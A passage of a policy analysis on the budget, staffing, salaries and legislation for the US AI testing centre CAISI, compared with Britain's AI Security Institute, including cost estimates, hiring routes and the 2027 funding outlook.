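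Waiting periods discourage staff from testing a model leniently in the hope of a job with its developer. British rules can make departing senior officials wait up to two years before taking certain jobs. Applying such a rule to every engineer would deter people who join UK AISI for a short "tour of duty", because their skills would go out of date during two years away from frontier models. Governments could pay people during a shorter wait, or let them take research jobs at once and bar them only from lobbying their old colleagues. A lobbying ban would deter hardly any recruits, because few engineers want to be lobbyists.

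## What rebuilding would cost, and whether government can hire the people

CAISI could hardly afford to pay former testers during a waiting period, because it has little money even to employ them. It had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, which ended in September. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. The Institute for Progress estimated in May 2026 that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job, and $84 million for all its tasks under the AI Action Plan.

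### How the $84 million adds up

The think tank sorted CAISI's duties into four workstreams and estimated how many people each would need, partly by talking to evaluation organisations and looking at UK AISI's staffing. It put the cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year. That is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. The multiplier is close to NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries.

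It then added leaders and support staff, with one support post for every six to ten technical ones, and 10% for overhead. It added another 10% of that total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing power.

| Part of the full version | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
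| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million |
| Overhead | about $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1 million |
| Computing power | about $5.7 million |
| Total | $84 million |

The think tank gives the first four sums and the total, and the others are calculated from its percentages. The amount left for leadership and support would pay for about 36 posts, or one for every four in the workstreams. That is more than the ratio the think tank describes would give, so it may have used more than these percentages to reach its figures.

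If CAISI spent $15 million only on staff, it would pay for about 43 posts at $350,000 each. After overhead, contracts and computing, the money would pay for about 33 posts, including the director and office staff. The full version would employ about 185 people.

A limited CAISI could still run its core tests for weapons, hacking and hidden backdoors on new American and foreign models. It would have little time to help the intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad, and none to write AI incidents into industry standards. The larger budget would mostly pay for more kinds of tests, more frequent testing, and joint work with other agencies.

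### The assumptions that matter most

Pay affects the estimate most, because nearly every other cost is calculated as a percentage of it. If average pay were 10% higher, the total would rise by about $8 million. The think tank used the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

It also assumed that CAISI's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. This seems too optimistic, given how quickly tests of textbook virology went out of date. If CAISI has to keep replacing its tests, the $24.6 million for developing them will be a permanent cost.

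The sums for contracts and computing look small too. Two trials a year the size of the one in Cambridge, roughly what the METR author proposed, would cost $3.8 million, more than half of the contracts budget. Anthropic has promised the government computing power for tests, which would help, but CAISI would then depend on a company for the computing power to test that company's own models.

The think tank expected CAISI to develop its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests with departments that have the expertise, such as Homeland Security or Energy. But Congress had dissolved Homeland Security's weapons-of-mass-destruction office on 30 April. The $84 million would therefore pay for AI testers, but not for the weapons specialists they would have to borrow from elsewhere. A government that wanted only weapons and cyber tests could save money by leaving out some of the standards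 and industry work.

### Does Britain spend six times as much, or eight?

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. The figures differ mainly because ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress, while Transformer adds $5 million for that year's half of the loan.

UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At the October 2026 exchange rate, that was about $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. "Almost six" is therefore right for the $15 million figure, and "eight" is slightly low for the $10 million figure. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so 8.9 is now the better ratio to use unless the Commerce Department has found other money.

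The science ministry, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so the British advantage is larger than the difference in budgets.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. That looks too high. Britain's public spending is about £1.35 trillion and American federal spending is about $7 trillion, so the equivalent would be roughly $340 million. Even that is only a loose guide, because the British total includes schools and other services that American states and cities mostly pay for, and because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country.

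The gap is about to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over three years, that would add £40 million a year.

### What the jobs pay

The table compares salaries for people who might test models for weapons risks. The British figures come from the institute's 2025 job ads. The BBC reported in March 2026 that OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 for its post on chemical and biological risks, almost twice what Anthropic was offering for its weapons specialist.

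| Post | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary US federal scale, Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Senior US federal scientist, 2025 | Up to about $226,000 |
| Specially paid US technical expert | Up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000 |
| UK AISI technical staff | About £65,000–£145,000 ($87,000–$194,000) |
| Anthropic weapons specialist | Roughly $250,000 |
| OpenAI chemical and biological risk researcher | Up to $455,000 |

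OpenAI's maximum salary is 2.3 times the top of the ordinary federal scale, and AI companies usually add shares that may become worth more than the salary. The salary for Anthropic's weapons job is closer to what the government could pay. An experienced Army chemist would earn more there, but not vastly more.

The UK AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil-service salary. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension, but base salary excludes the allowance. For someone whose allowance makes up half their pay, the contribution is worth about 14% of total pay.

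The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff even though its best-paid posts pay about the same as the top of the ordinary American scale. It helps that salaries in London are generally lower and that the institute offers early access to frontier models, freedom from commercial pressure and the chance to publish. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, whereas most American civil-service posts are open only to citizens. CAISI can offer early access too, but officials told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations. A good researcher who expects to build a career on published work would need much higher pay to make up for that.

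### Ways to hire outside the ordinary rules

The law already lets NIST appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary pay scale, so it could recruit a few senior people who would not accept an ordinary federal salary. But the limit covers all of NIST, and the full version of CAISI would have about 150 posts in its workstreams alone.

Hiring can be months faster for excepted posts, which are exempt from the usual competitive process, and the Institute for Progress says some can also pay more than the ordinary maximum. They suit an AI engineer who has another offer and won't wait for a hiring panel. People in these posts often have weaker protection against dismissal in their first two years, and candidates may remember the attempted firings of February 2025.

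Temporary exchanges are probably the quickest way to get weapons expertise. A university or non-profit can lend a scientist under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, normally for up to two years and at most four. Another agency can lend a virologist or a nuclear physicist and keep paying their salary. Exchanges move specialists to CAISI without increasing the total number, and an agency that has just lost a quarter of its staff may refuse to lend any. The Institute for Progress calls such measures piecemeal and thinks they would not be enough even for a limited CAISI.

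Fellowships bring in younger researchers for a year or two and let both sides find out whether they suit each other. Congress could help fund them by passing the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from companies and philanthropists to support the agency's work. The foundation could move faster than the civil service and pay for things Congress won't. It would also let AI companies help pay for the people who test their models, so it would need strict rules about which donors can support which work, and money from philanthropists with no stake in a developer would be safer.

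Contracts with the national laboratories are the best way to get nuclear expertise. Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so federal pay scales don't apply to them, and many already have clearances and secure rooms. At $350,000 a person, the whole contracts budget in the $84 million estimate would pay for about 20 scientists. They could write questions and grade answers, but CAISI would still need its own people to get the best performance out of the model and to notice a badly designed test. Some laboratories have partnerships with the companies whose models they would test.

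### The bills and the 2027 budget

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the agency may do and how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation provides the money. Most of the bills on CAISI are authorisations, so even if one passes, CAISI's budget might not increase.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law, is the bill that has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Its text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and give CAISI up to 15 specially paid experts of its own. It would keep testing voluntary and give the director no power to regulate.

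One clause would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency discussion it convenes on AI policy. This would cost nothing and might matter more than the money. Had it been in force, officials would have had to invite Chris Fall to the first talks about withdrawing Fable 5.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing the limit on experts, then withdrew both amendments, admitting that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but didn't want to endanger the bill, and promised to return to the question. The obstacle, according to Transformer, is a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations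 Committee, currently $20 million.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, draft of 2 June 2026) would authorise $100 million a year for three years and set no limit on the number of specially paid experts. It would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without an appropriation from Congress. If six companies shared a bill of $100 million, each would pay about $17 million, which is little for a frontier developer. The Food and Drug Administration already gets almost half its budget from fees on companies it regulates, including makers of drugs, medical devices and tobacco products. Critics worry that an agency may become too eager to please the companies that fund it, and this risk would be greater for a tester funded by only a handful of companies than it is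 for the FDA.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill, S. 3952, in February 2026. According to the tracking site congress.wiki, it would extend NIST's power to hire technical experts through 2035, let agencies pay to use national laboratories for AI testing, and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government. The bill had not moved past introduction by May.

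CAISI's funding for 2027 is still undecided. In the spring of 2026 the president requested $27 million for it, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the wider spending bill by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would cut NIST's research budget by $119 million, to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies summary*. Congress could still protect CAISI within a smaller NIST, but CAISI would have to compete with laboratories that were losing funding.

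The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes negotiations over the bills as unfinished. Stopgap laws usually limit agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and bar new projects. For CAISI, that rate is only a maximum, because in 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which *up to* $10 million was for CAISI (Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*).

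The table uses the Institute for Progress's rates to show how many staff of all kinds each sum would support.

| Source of the figure | Per year | Staff | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | 22 | Basis for the current stopgap |
| The same, with the loan | About $15 million | 33 | Loan covered 2025 and 2026 only |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 44 | Approved in committee, 25 June |
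| President's 2027 request | $27 million | 59 | Congress still negotiating |
| CNAS proposal | $59.2 million | 130 | Think-tank recommendation |
| Full version, Institute for Progress | $84 million | 185 | Think-tank estimate |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | 220 | Discussion draft |

The administration could do some of this without Congress. NIST's main research account is about $1.1 billion a year, and the Institute for Progress says NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, which could pay for computers or a laboratory trial but is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

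### Should CAISI move?

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department is the best equipped to test AI models for weapons risks because it has the nuclear laboratories, secure facilities and supercomputers. The Pentagon knows how armed forces would use a model, and the State Department could help with international agreements, but neither strength would help much in testing whether a novice can grow a virus with a model's help.

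Moving CAISI out of NIST would create problems that supporters of the move seldom consider. CAISI would lose access to NIST's special hiring power and need a new one, which the Great American AI Act would provide. Companies signed their testing agreements with a civilian standards body and might want to renegotiate them with the Pentagon. Staff who are already unsure about their jobs might leave because of the upheaval.

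Neither main bill would move CAISI out of the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST, while the AI Security and Innovation Act would only let the commerce secretary study whether to do so. Britain went further in July 2026, when ministers said UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports. That should give the institute more influence, but it had already tested dozens of models from inside the science ministry. CAISI's lack of money and staff seems a more urgent problem than its place in government, and the labs' specialists can work with it wherever it sits.

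### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Young would have to reintroduce theirs as members of the minority. The bills may still have a better chance than before, because the committee vote on CAISI was unanimous, Obernolte's partner on the larger draft is a Democrat, and the new House majority can change the rule behind the $20 million ceiling.

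Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate committee that oversees NIST. In October, she and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the White House for more specialists at CAISI, as Johnson reported. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects a push for AI guardrails and aggressive oversight of the cuts at CISA. Committees will be able to demand documents about why CAISI stopped publishing and who removed Collin Burns.

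President Trump still has to sign any law, including the spending bills. His budget request for 2028 is due in February, and the Institute for Progress considers it the administration's strongest way to raise later budgets. Money from that request would not normally arrive before October 2027. CAISI will probably stay close to its present size for most of the coming year, unless the current negotiations produce a surprise.

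### Weapons specialists take longer

A good AI engineer can start testing models within weeks of arriving. Training a new specialist in dangerous viruses takes about five or six years for a doctorate, and usually some years of supervised research after that. Security clearance adds further delay. In the United States, a Top Secret clearance has recently taken around eight months. UK AISI's biological research post requires Developed Vetting, which AISI warns applicants usually calls for at least ten years of residence in Britain. A virologist hired from abroad may therefore be unable to see the intelligence that the job involves.

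So for the next few years, extra money will mostly shift existing weapons specialists between jobs or keep them where they are. People who left in 2025 may be the cheapest to recruit because they are already trained. Under a long-standing American rule, someone who returns within two years can usually regain a clearance without a full new investigation. For the many who left the payroll in September 2025, that period ends in September 2027.

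The White House initiative on biological risks, reported in August 2026, has senior officials paying attention to the subject again, but the cyber office involved has no team of virologists to replace the advisers who left. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Paul Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under President Biden, as saying that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, thinks the worst biological dangers are some way off, which leaves time to prepare. If she is right, students who start a doctorate now might finish in time to help; otherwise, the government will have to rely on specialists it can borrow or persuade to return.

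Britain has put more money into biology. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will work on defence rather than model testing, but it should employ the sort of scientists UK AISI needs to consult. The companies are contributing less than the value of the credits suggests, because running a model costs them much less than they charge customers.

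### Is money wasted without continuity?

Some former officials would object that none of this spending will last. A scientist who worked on biotechnology and security under both President Trump and President Biden told the Washington Post that when administrations change "there's a lot of continuity that just gets disrupted". Another former official thought the White House had lost the ability to make policy with "staying power". CAISI has had two directors and an acting head since April. The government could use a larger budget to hire people and then lose them in the next political dispute.

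The numbers support the objection. If technical staff stayed two years on average, a CAISI with 150 technical posts would have to hire about 75 people a year. A recruit who waited eight months for a clearance would be unable to do classified work for a third of that time. The two-year exchanges and fellowships make hiring easier but also increase turnover.

But a centre can keep its tests and past results after people leave. UK AISI's first research director, Yarin Gal, has moved on, but the institute still runs its tests and compares new models with old results. The next team can use a simulated network or a confidential set of questions for as long as it remains difficult enough. The centre mostly loses the judgment needed to tell when a test is outdated or a result looks wrong, which a new team may take a year or more to acquire. Money spent on a short-lived team is therefore partly wasted,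 especially in biology and chemistry, where replacements are scarce.

Congress could reduce the waste by making the money more predictable. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI could keep unspent funds from one year to the next, and its fees would continue during a budget dispute. But the section that creates the centre would expire after three years. The AI Security and Innovation Act would expire after five. If it became law this month, CAISI's legal basis would lapse in December 2031, about when a virology student who starts a doctorate now would finish. The lapse would come nine months before the end of the last year for which the bill authorises money.
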